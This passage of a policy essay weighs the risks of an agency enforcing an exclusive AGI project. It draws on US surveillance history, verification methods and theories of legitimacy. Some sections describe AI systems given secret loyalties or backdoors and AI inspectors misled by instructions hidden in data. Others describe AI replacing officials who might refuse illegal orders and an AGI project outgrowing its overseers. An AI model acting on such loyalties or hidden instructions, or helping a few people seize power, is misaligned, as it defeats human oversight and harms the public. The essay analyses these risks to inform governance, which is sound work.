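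Analysts could look up a phone number only if they had reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism, but they could then follow a chain of three calls from it. In an example from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, each person in the chain has 75 new contacts, so the third step alone covers 75 × 75 × 75 numbers, or more than 420,000.

In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking incoming records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard. For several months the court made the NSA seek its approval for individual searches, but the public knew nothing about this.

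Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. Three months earlier, the director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next month.

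The replacement left the records with the telephone companies and let the NSA request particular ones. In 2018 the NSA began deleting three years of these records because companies had sent some it had no right to receive. It shut the system down the following year.

An agency enforcing a monopoly on AGI could easily repeat the argument about relevance, saying that it needed every data centre's records because any data centre could be hosting part of a hidden training run.

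### Searches of Americans' messages

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) explains that the agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and people in the United States. The FBI can then search the data for a particular American without a warrant.

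It did so up to 3.4 million times in 2021, according to the intelligence agencies' own report. That figure counts repeated searches, so it overstates the number of people affected, and more than half of the searches came from one investigation of foreign hackers. But many searches broke the rules. Common Dreams' *Congress Must End Warrantless Spying Program* (2026), citing the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, reports searches for 141 Black Lives Matter protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found many of the violations and reported them to the FISA court, which later released censored versions of its rulings.

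Oversight worked better here than it had with COINTELPRO. The FBI changed its software in 2021 so that agents no longer searched the data by default, and Congress tightened the rules in 2024. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) reports 7,413 searches in the year to November 2025, up from 5,518 the year before but still a tiny fraction of the 2021 total.

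Those figures may be too low. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes a secret 2026 ruling that criticised the use of filters to find Americans' messages without logging it as a search. The FBI says more than 99 per cent of its searches follow the rules, but auditors cannot check unrecorded searches. Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the court still approved another year of surveillance.

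Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026, but collection under it continued. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that existing court orders run until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who also leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected.

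Congress kept renewing Section 702 partly because it has benefits. NEPM quotes Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, who notes that the government credits the law with helping to disrupt terrorist attacks and identify Chinese hackers. An AI monitoring system that caught a few dangerous projects would be just as hard to give up.

These three cases suggest that misuse of surveillance can take a long time to discover. COINTELPRO ran for nearly 15 years before the burglary, and the NSA had collected telephone records for more than 11 years when Snowden confirmed it. The cases can't show how often governments misuse surveillance, because they are famous for going wrong, and misuse that stays secret leaves no public record.

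### Objections to Bostrom

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but points out that nobody can test it in the usual way, since it covers all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis" that, even with today's weak policing, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable. Bostrom's defenders can answer that the friendly hypothesis is no better proven. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Uncertainty still weakens the case for surveillance, and Bostrom accepts that the strength of that case is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true.

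A second objection is that surveillance could itself cause a catastrophe by making a dictatorship permanent. Suppose the chance of technological devastation is 10 per cent and surveillance would halve it. If a permanent dictatorship were equally bad, surveillance would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of one by less than 5 percentage points. If surveillance cut the chance of devastation by only a tenth, the limit would be 1 point. These limits may be too high, since humanity could recover from some of the disasters Bostrom counts as devastation, but by definition not from a permanent dictatorship.

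Bostrom's best reply is that a government that waited for a disaster might build a cruder system in a panic, so building one carefully in calm conditions could reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. That is plausible if the carefully built system replaces the cruder one. But a frightened government could also take over the existing system and remove its safeguards, which would be quicker than building a new one.

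In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković says he thinks surveillance might also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but repression plausibly radicalises some people. Bostrom suggests in his paper that halving the number of such people might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because even a few could be enough. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would add only about as much risk, which partly answers Ćirković's concern.

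Ćirković would prefer to map future technologies so that researchers could avoid the most dangerous ones. This would be less intrusive than watching everyone, but he acknowledges that critics may find the task too complex. The map could also help someone looking for a weapon. It would add little for AGI, which companies are already trying to build despite warnings about the danger.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that Bostrom assumes a state with the power to prevent a disaster would use that power to prevent it. Bostrom could reply that he describes what institutions would need to be able to do to be effective, and does not promise that real ones would do it. That reply would defend his logic, but a government deciding whether to build the surveillance system would still have to predict how real officials would behave.

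Bostrom and Nielsen hope that better design could reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. Nielsen calls for "provably beneficial surveillance", with guarantees strong enough to protect existing liberties. He finds it encouraging that most past systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. Technical guarantees would have to bind the people who run the system as well as those who search it. The telephone-records programme required analysts to have reasonable suspicion, but the NSA's own automated checks violated that rule for more than two years.

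## Limits that could be placed on the enforcer

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five tests for any new measure. One is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. An exclusive project would concentrate power in a single organisation, so its supporters would have to show that they could restrain both the project and its enforcer. Most of the available restraints are ordinary parts of constitutional government, which have a mixed record even against officials with no technical advantage over judges and legislators. An AGI enforcer might have much better AI than either.

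### Separating the inspectors from the project

Inspectors who work for the project could pass it a rival's training methods, or lower the compute limit whenever an outsider began to catch up. The usual remedy is a separate agency with its own head, staff and budget, which inspects the project under the same rules as everyone else.

The nuclear industry shows why it matters to separate regulation from promotion. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to different agencies. Japan left its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and found that the regulators lacked expertise. Japan set up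 an independent regulator in 2012.

Legal independence doesn't protect an inspectorate from the governments that fund it. José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, was unanimously reappointed in 2000. Two years later the United States, a major funder, campaigned to remove him, and member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States complained of bad management, while Bustani said it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could also recall the head of the technical body before the end of a term.

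Late payments have left the IAEA, like the OPCW, short of money. The United States and China account for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, and The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it might be unable to meet its legal obligations. The EU complained in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* that more than half of the IAEA's members had not paid and that the agency could cover operations only until mid-August. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, adds that the State Department had itself credited the two agencies concerned with advancing American national security.

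An AI inspectorate would need more inspectors than the IAEA, which has about 800 and carries out almost 3,000 field activities a year. At that rate, visiting each of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts once would take three to ten years. A levy on chips could provide a steadier income than government contributions. A one per cent levy on a $30,000 chip would raise $300 million for every million chips sold. But legislators could then no longer restrain a misbehaving inspectorate by cutting its budget.

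Governments also press inspectors to take sides. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* reports that the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, told the IAEA at its 2026 conference to name those responsible for attacks on nuclear plants instead of only recording the attacks. The agency has staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russia controls, so it has reason to be careful about whom it offends.

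If inspectors of an AGI project used the project's own models to search its records for violations, they would be trusting the organisation they were inspecting. They would need independent models and the right to test each new project model before the project used it. If the independent models fell far enough behind the project's, the inspectors might not understand what they were testing.

### Expiry dates and renewal votes

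An expiry date forces a government to justify its powers again. How well it works depends on who has to act when the date arrives.

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends an emergency after one year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress succeeded in 2023, when President Biden signed its resolution ending the Covid emergency.

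A stricter law would end the power unless both chambers voted to keep it. Renewal may still become routine, because few legislators want to risk voting against a security law shortly before an attack it might have prevented. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Parliament had to renew the Act's powers regularly, and did so in one form or another until a permanent law replaced them in 2001.

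The MIRI draft treaty has no expiry date. In an emergency, the head of the enforcing body can immediately tighten the limits on training, clusters or research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is a useful check because the council does not have to act to end the restriction. The draft does not specify whether the head could impose a similar restriction the day after the first one lapses. All members are invited to a review conference every three years, but only the council can amend the treaty.

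Fist and colleagues report that AI capabilities in software development are doubling every seven months. At that rate, they would grow about 35-fold in the three years between conferences. An exclusive project could outgrow its overseers' ability to control it before they first vote on its future. Shorter terms would help, perhaps with an extra vote before each large training run, but rivals could prepare to resume work on the day the enforcer's powers were due to lapse.

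### Warrants, appeals and compensation

A warrant requires officials to persuade a judge before they search. The US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection, and it sets a higher standard for challenge inspections than for routine ones. An AI law could also require warrants, with a lower standard for searching large data centres and a requirement for specific evidence of a violation before searching homes and small businesses.

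Judges may approve nearly everything if they hear only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret court that oversees American intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications. That count understates the court's scrutiny, because the government changes or withdraws weak requests. The court's chief judge found that about a quarter of applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially during review. A permanent lawyer for the people under suspicion, cleared to see the evidence, would make the hearings less one-sided.

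Appeals matter most when officials can act before holding a hearing. The Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi was on a UN sanctions list from 2001 to 2012. When his assets were frozen, he could not see the evidence against him. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his rights by applying the sanctions without a hearing, and the Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year to review such cases. A researcher on a list of people forbidden to do AI work would need access to a similar review process. Article XI of the MIRI draft lets member states raise disputes, but provides no hearing for companies or individuals.

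An appeal also has to be quick. Anthropic's models were back online before any court had ruled on the order that led it to withdraw them. A better rule would cancel a shutdown order automatically unless a judge confirmed it within, say, seven days. The enforcer could still mislead the judge. If its AI had written the technical analysis and nobody outside the project could check it, a company would have little chance of winning an appeal. Courts would therefore need their own experts and computing power to check the analysis.

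Compensating owners would make enforcement fairer and encourage them to come forward. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many semi-automatic guns and bought back about 650,000 firearms for roughly A$304 million, which it raised through a temporary tax. Buying back a million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, and the enforcer would have to find more money each time it lowered the limit. It should also pay for lost business when an inspection finds nothing. These costs would restrain a government less if its project was earning enormous profits from AGI, because it could afford to pay everyone and keep lowering the limit.

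### Publishing limits and enforcement actions

An enforcer should publish its compute limit, because companies can't obey a limit they don't know. It should also publish how many sites it searches, how many searches find nothing, which orders it issues, and how often courts overturn them. It could delay publishing details that would help someone evade detection.

An enforcer could keep a company's data secret and still report publicly on its work. Scher and colleagues point out that IAEA staff can face criminal penalties for leaking confidential information, yet the agency regularly publishes detailed findings. It has issued more than 360 public reports on Zaporizhzhia alone. The MIRI draft requires a state to explain a strike publicly, but it lets the head of the technical body decide whether to publish detailed results from tests of new models.

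Disclosure to the government would do little to restrain a government-owned project. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have AI developers send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. If a national project replaced those developers, one part of the government would be reporting to another. Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure, except for especially sensitive information.

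The enforcer could still publish false figures. An outside auditor with access to the original records could catch simple omissions, but would struggle if advanced AI had forged a consistent set of records.

### Proving compliance without revealing the data

Inspectors who collect secrets become targets for spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. Inspectors would have less information to lose or misuse if they could check compliance without seeing the data.

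A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector verify a claim without learning anything else. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind inspector doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, she is always right. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is almost certain that the balls differ, but he hasn't learned which is red.

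*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A developer publishes a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. An auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well that exact model did. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust them to suit the questions. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof takes an estimated 131 seconds and checking it takes less than half a second. These estimates come from adding up measurements of the main operations, and frontier models are much larger.

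The method shows what a model can do, not how much computing power went into training it. Proving how a model was trained takes far longer. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition model. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

Secure hardware is faster. A chip can run an approved check in a sealed area and release only the answer, but the inspector has to trust a chip that a determined attacker might break. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service as evidence that running language models this way is becoming practical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check training, which is to rerun selected pieces of a fine-tuning run in a sealed area and compare the results with the developer's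 records. If 1 per cent of the pieces were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false piece about 95 per cent of the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the tools most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature.

Another option is to let an AI system read the secret data and report only whether it found a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this could take one to four years to develop, but warns that models capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy. The developer might trick the AI inspector with instructions hidden in the data, and an exclusive project would be unusually good at devising such tricks. Neither this method nor a zero-knowledge proof would reveal a model the project had never declared.

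Governments might not use these methods even if they work. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes that measured plutonium in a closed container and showed inspectors only a red or green light, but never used them in real inspections.

### Shared control of shutdowns and strikes

Several governments could share the power to switch off chips that depend on digital licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews some designs in which each licence needs approval from all or most of a group of governments. If every government must approve each renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing.

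The table shows how the voting rule changes the risks for a group of five governments. It assumes that each one independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing without good reason and an 80 per cent chance of refusing when a shutdown is necessary.

| Approvals needed to renew | Refusals needed to shut down | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that a necessary shutdown happens |
|---|---|---|---|
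| 5 | 1 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three approvals looks like a reasonable compromise. The figures would be worse if the governments were allies that tended to vote together, or if one could pressure the others.

A related proposal would require several governments to sign before a large training run could begin, but it has no prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it speculative, partly because nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what happens when a government doesn't respond. It also cites an estimate that built-in controls on chips, once developed, would take another four years to spread widely. An AGI project might finish before then. A project with superhuman engineers might also find a flaw in the controls or design chips that lack them.

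Military strikes are harder to control jointly. From 1959 to 1963, launching the American-supplied Thor nuclear missiles in Britain required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. The arrangement did not limit the many other weapons that the United States controlled alone. A treaty could require a vote before any strike that was not urgent, whereas the MIRI draft lets a state attack first and face review later. But no lock would stop a state from using its own aircraft, so the rule would depend on other states being willing and able to punish violations. They might not be able to if the attacker also controlled the AGI.

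### A monopoly on pre-training only

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has suggested narrowing the monopoly. A single project would carry out pre-training, the first stage, and check the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell them. The project could not do any of this itself, so it would have no customers to overcharge and no large profits to spend on political influence. Western companies would still compete, but not to train the largest model.

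Limiting the monopoly to pre-training would reduce the coercion needed to enforce it. AI companies would have to give up only that part of their work, and inspectors could concentrate on the large clusters it requires. Researchers could keep improving products, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers.

A monopoly confined to one business has a precedent. In 1956 the telephone company AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of most unregulated business and to license its patents. It kept its telephone monopoly but largely stayed out of the computer industry until its break-up in 1984. The courts could enforce the agreement fairly easily, because AT&T could not sell computers in secret.

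The boundary would be harder to police in AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways around a limit on training compute. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, use one model to train another, enlarge a model after its initial training, or let it work longer on each question. Davidson's companies would need to do some of these things to make products. The enforcer would have to decide when an adapted model had become a new frontier model, and again examine how companies used fairly small amounts of computing power.

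The project's weights would also be harder to protect if it gave them to six companies, because thieves could steal them from any of the six as well as from the project. The project could instead let the companies adapt the models on its own computers, but then it could see their work and cut off their access.

Davidson would let the project build AI agents for its own research, because it would need them to develop and test models. These agents might improve one another much faster than the companies or the inspectors could follow. Keeping the project out of the market would limit its commercial power, but it could still end up with the most capable AI in the world. Davidson acknowledges that more work is needed on whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

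## Whether the enforcer threatens legitimacy more than the project does

An enforcer would start coercing people long before the project had built anything. The project would need little power over outsiders at first, but it might be able to dominate everyone if it succeeded. Several theories of legitimacy help in judging whether the enforcer or the project is the greater threat.

### Three accounts of legitimacy

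In the sociological sense, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. Weber thought they might believe this because the government follows legal rules, because it is traditional, or because they are devoted to a leader. An AGI enforcer could meet this standard by persuading the public, whatever methods it used. This is a serious flaw in the standard, because the enforcer might have the world's best AI to do the persuading.

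In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) objects that Weber's definition makes it hard to explain why people stop accepting a government. For Beetham, power is legitimate if it fits people's existing beliefs about how power should work. He gives the example of Britain, where people believed in representation, so the electoral system's legitimacy weakened as election results moved further from the parties' shares of the vote, even before the public complained.

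Beetham sets three tests for legitimate power. The powerful must gain and use their power according to established rules. Those rules must fit beliefs that rulers and ruled share, including beliefs about who should hold power and what serves the general interest. The ruled must also show their consent through actions such as voting, swearing an oath or signing an agreement, even if they act out of self-interest. *Energy policy by beauty contests*, a paper on regional sustainability policy, repeats his terms for failing each test. Breaking the rules makes power illegitimate, a mismatch between rules and beliefs is a "legitimacy deficit", and the withdrawal of consent is "delegitimation".

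Beetham also thinks that asking people whether they consider a government legitimate is the wrong way to find out whether it is. This matters for opinion polls on AI, because even a large majority in favor of strict government control of AI would not show that people accepted one project's exemption from it.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, discuss the normative legitimacy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They reject the idea that every state must consent, because that would give dictatorships a veto. They also reject worldwide democracy as a requirement, since there is no global political community to support it. Their own standard has three parts:

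- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights must continue to consent. This is not enough by itself, because a weak state may have no real choice about joining.
- The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no practical alternative could greatly improve on, and its conduct must broadly match its stated rules and goals.
- Outsiders must be able to get reliable information about the institution, criticise its goals and challenge who holds it to account.

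Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to the rules on conduct if the alternatives are grim and the institution is able and willing to correct its faults. Someone who thinks a race to AGI might kill everyone could rely on that exception.

In a footnote, they describe a much stronger form of legitimacy that philosophers usually attribute to states, which includes the right to coerce people into compliance and to keep others out of the same field by force. They consider this too strong for global institutions, which generally have no coercive power. An AGI enforcer would claim both rights, so meeting the standard for a trade organisation would not be enough to make it legitimate.

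### Necessity and proportion

Even a legitimate institution can coerce people wrongly, so courts in many countries apply two further tests when a government restricts someone's rights. The restriction must be necessary, meaning nothing milder would work as well, and proportionate, meaning it prevents enough harm to justify the harm it causes.

Requiring enforcement to be proportionate to the harm it prevents does little to limit it when the feared harm is human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify their treaty. With 8 billion people alive, a measure that cut that risk from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent would save 800,000 lives on average, which might seem to justify searching almost any home. The calculation depends on the 10 per cent estimate, on which experts disagree. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading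 AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Necessity is a better restraint because the enforcer has to compare each measure with a milder one. Suppose monitoring 1,000 large data centres removes 90 per cent of the risk and monitoring a million small businesses removes another 1 per cent. The whole system would remove 91 per cent, but officials would have to justify monitoring the businesses by the last 1 per cent alone.

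### Judging the project and the enforcer separately

A legislature could lawfully set up an exclusive project. The project's staff would consent by signing contracts, and its member states by signing a treaty. Beetham's requirement that power serve the general interest would be harder to meet, since outsiders might doubt that a project mostly owned by one country would benefit them.

The enforcer would do worse than the project on all three of Beetham's tests. A statute could make the enforcer's work legal at home, but most international lawyers would consider preventive strikes on foreign data centres illegal. Many people might agree that someone should stop dangerous AI, but a monopoly also needs them to believe that one project can safely build what nobody else can, and few people outside the project's member states have reason to believe that. A state that never joined the treaty has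 not consented to enforcement, and neither has a chip owner who lets inspectors in because they have a warrant.

The enforcer would also find it harder to meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard, because it would search premises, detain people and perhaps bomb buildings. If it attacked weak states but spared nuclear-armed ones, it would apply its own rules inconsistently. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar criticism of the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

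The project would have to keep its weights and methods secret, and the enforcer would not want to reveal how it finds hidden chips. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic examine the car, and so gives the buyer good reason to suspect a fault. Some of the project's and enforcer's secrecy would be justified, but the public would then depend on outside auditors who could see the evidence.

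So the enforcer looks worse if we compare only what each organisation does to people, but the project's main threat is what it could do. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A project that could disarm every state would put everyone in that position, even if it never searched a building.

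### Why the enforcer may be the greater threat

The enforcer's power would extend to people who had never dealt with the project. Someone who distrusts an AI company can usually refuse to work for it or buy from it, but a university laboratory with 20 chips could not refuse the enforcer's inspection on the grounds that it had no interest in AGI.

The enforcer would also have to last for as long as anyone else could build AGI. A project can finish its work or close, but people will still know how to train neural networks. Wartime emergency powers at least have a natural end, whereas an AGI enforcer's task would tend to grow as training methods improved.

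Enforcement could also remove the enforcer's most capable critics. Buchanan and Keohane's standard depends on outsiders who can check an institution's claims. In AI, many of those outsiders work at rival companies or publish research on advanced models. If the enforcer closed the companies and restricted the research, fewer people could check its claim that a training run was dangerous. If the project also controlled the enforcer, the only organisation with full expertise would have a stake in whether the run was judged dangerous.

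An enforcer without AGI, however, would be an intrusive but fairly ordinary security agency. Courts, legislatures, voters and foreign governments could resist it, as they have resisted others, but they might be unable to resist a project that had built superintelligence.

The enforcer is therefore probably the greater threat to legitimacy while the project is still trying to build AGI, but the project becomes the greater threat if it succeeds. The threats are also connected, because the enforcer would remove the rivals that might restrain the project, and the project could supply AI that let the enforcer operate with far fewer people.

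### How AI could replace people who might refuse

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would no longer need these people if AI systems that obeyed him could carry out the key functions of the state.

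The same would be true of someone trying to become a dictator. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system before its release. Without proper oversight, they could use it to gain power for themselves, and they might need far fewer conspirators than a traditional coup does.

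Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is only 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only ten people, the chance rises to 60 per cent, and with three people it is 86 per cent. Real officials influence one another, and a leader would choose the most loyal, so large groups are less protective in practice than in this calculation, but a small group would still be much easier to control.

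In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three dangers. An organisation's leaders could make its AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to obey the law while serving that person. A few people could have sole access to AI good enough at planning, hacking or designing weapons to help them take over.

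An exclusive project would make all three worse. It would have sole access to the best AI by design, and its leaders would not have to compete with developers who offered more trustworthy systems. Secret loyalties would be harder to discover because fewer independent experts could expose them, as Hadshar and Davidson point out in a note for Forethought.

The enforcer could become dangerous before anyone built AGI. Today it would need analysts to read data-centre records, lawyers to prepare warrants and inspectors to visit sites. Any of them could object if a director tried to shut down a critic's company on a false accusation. If AI read the records and prepared the warrants, and chips stopped working without a digital licence, a few officials might be able to shut the company down by themselves.

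Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. The American government may not welcome that, judging by its dispute with Anthropic over the tasks that Claude refuses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that someone could take control of automated military systems through hidden backdoors, insiders' instructions or hacking, so even a system trained to obey the law might end up serving whoever took control of it.

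### Whether MIRI's defence covers a monopoly

Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. They expect that a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would build it with minimal public oversight. If the system obeyed the people in charge, it might give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and little could stop them from making their rule permanent.

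The figure of one to ten people is a guess, and it may underestimate what governments can do. American officials made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but they could do this only because they knew about the models. A company that kept its best system secret could fit MIRI's description quite well, as the hypothetical executive did.

Scher and colleagues also point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research. They suggest limiting misuse through international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Nuclear inspections are a reassuring precedent, but surveillance is less so because American agencies misused their powers for a long time.

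The argument Scher and colleagues make works best for the ban they propose. Under a ban, a corrupt government could misuse chip records, but nobody would have a superintelligence to misuse. Governments would also gain time to decide how to control one. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might refuse to lift the ban until they had dealt with the risk that AI would concentrate power. A monopoly would create the same monitoring system, and would also create a superintelligence if the project succeeded.

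Supporters of a monopoly could argue that a public project run by several governments might be safer than a company that answers to almost nobody. That is plausible if the governments share control, but MacAskill's proposed project would let the United States settle most questions alone. If one president directed the American votes, a handful of people could still control the system, and they would also control the enforcement against anyone who tried to build another.

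### What exclusivity adds to enforcement

A government worried about AGI could choose a less exclusive system. Licensed competition would let any developer train frontier models if it met strict safety and security conditions, while a universal ban would stop everyone from training them. The table compares both with an exclusive project, assuming each system applies worldwide.

| Measure | Licensed competition | Universal ban | Exclusive project |
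|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | To find unlicensed training | To find all frontier training | To find frontier training outside the project |
| Closing companies' frontier work | Only if they fail the conditions | All companies | All companies outside the project, however safe |
| Restricting research | Perhaps a few dangerous methods | Frontier methods, for everyone | Frontier methods, for outsiders |
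| Vetting and monitoring staff | At each licensed developer | Mainly researchers who might do banned work | At the project, plus outside researchers |
| Protecting new frontier weights | At each licensed developer | None to protect unless someone cheats | At the project, with monitoring of outsiders if they leak |
| Inspecting, sanctioning or attacking states | If they reject the common conditions | If they try to build AGI | If they try to build what the project is building |

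Much of the enforcement would exist under all three systems, so exclusivity is to blame for only part of it. Even licensed competition would need chip tracking and some way to deal with governments that refused to cooperate. An exclusive project might also need less vetting than licensed competition, because it would have one staff to check and one set of weights to guard.

To see what exclusivity adds, suppose five companies want to build AGI and three of them can meet strict safety conditions. Licensing would stop the two that can't, and a ban would stop all five. An exclusive project run by one of the three would stop the other four, including two that could meet every condition.

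To justify stopping those two, the government would have to show that competition makes even careful developers take risks, or that several projects are much harder to secure than one. It could not justify stopping them by saying they were unsafe. If tighter licence conditions could solve the problems of competition and security, a monopoly would fail the test of necessity.

An exclusive project would be coercive in a way that a ban would not, because it would stop outsiders from doing work that its own staff continued to do. Any leak of that work would also give the enforcer more people to monitor. The project's supporters could answer that a ban would delay the benefits of AGI, perhaps for decades. That delay is a real drawback, but it does not show that exclusivity is necessary, because licensed competition could also provide those benefits.

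### Whether one Western project would be better than several

Hadshar and Davidson examine both possible justifications for exclusivity. They think nobody should be confident about whether a single Western project would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could also slow that race. Competition can also encourage safety, since companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Combining Western computing power might extend the American lead and leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a government that had created that project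 to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

They are also unsure whether one project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and probably more government help, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. If it grew much larger than the separate companies combined, it might have more people and buildings to protect than they did.

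Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of several rivals, and less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also have closer ties to the government, if only because one president can work more closely with one project than with five. The government could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but it could also drop those requirements, whereas competing companies always have to sell good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the requirements.

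They suggest less drastic ways to stop one company from pulling too far ahead. The government could make the leader offer cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that accounts for better training methods. These rules would be coercive too, but they would spread access to AI instead of restricting it. They would also let more organisations hold dangerous weights, so they would be unsuitable if even the weaker models could cause a catastrophe.

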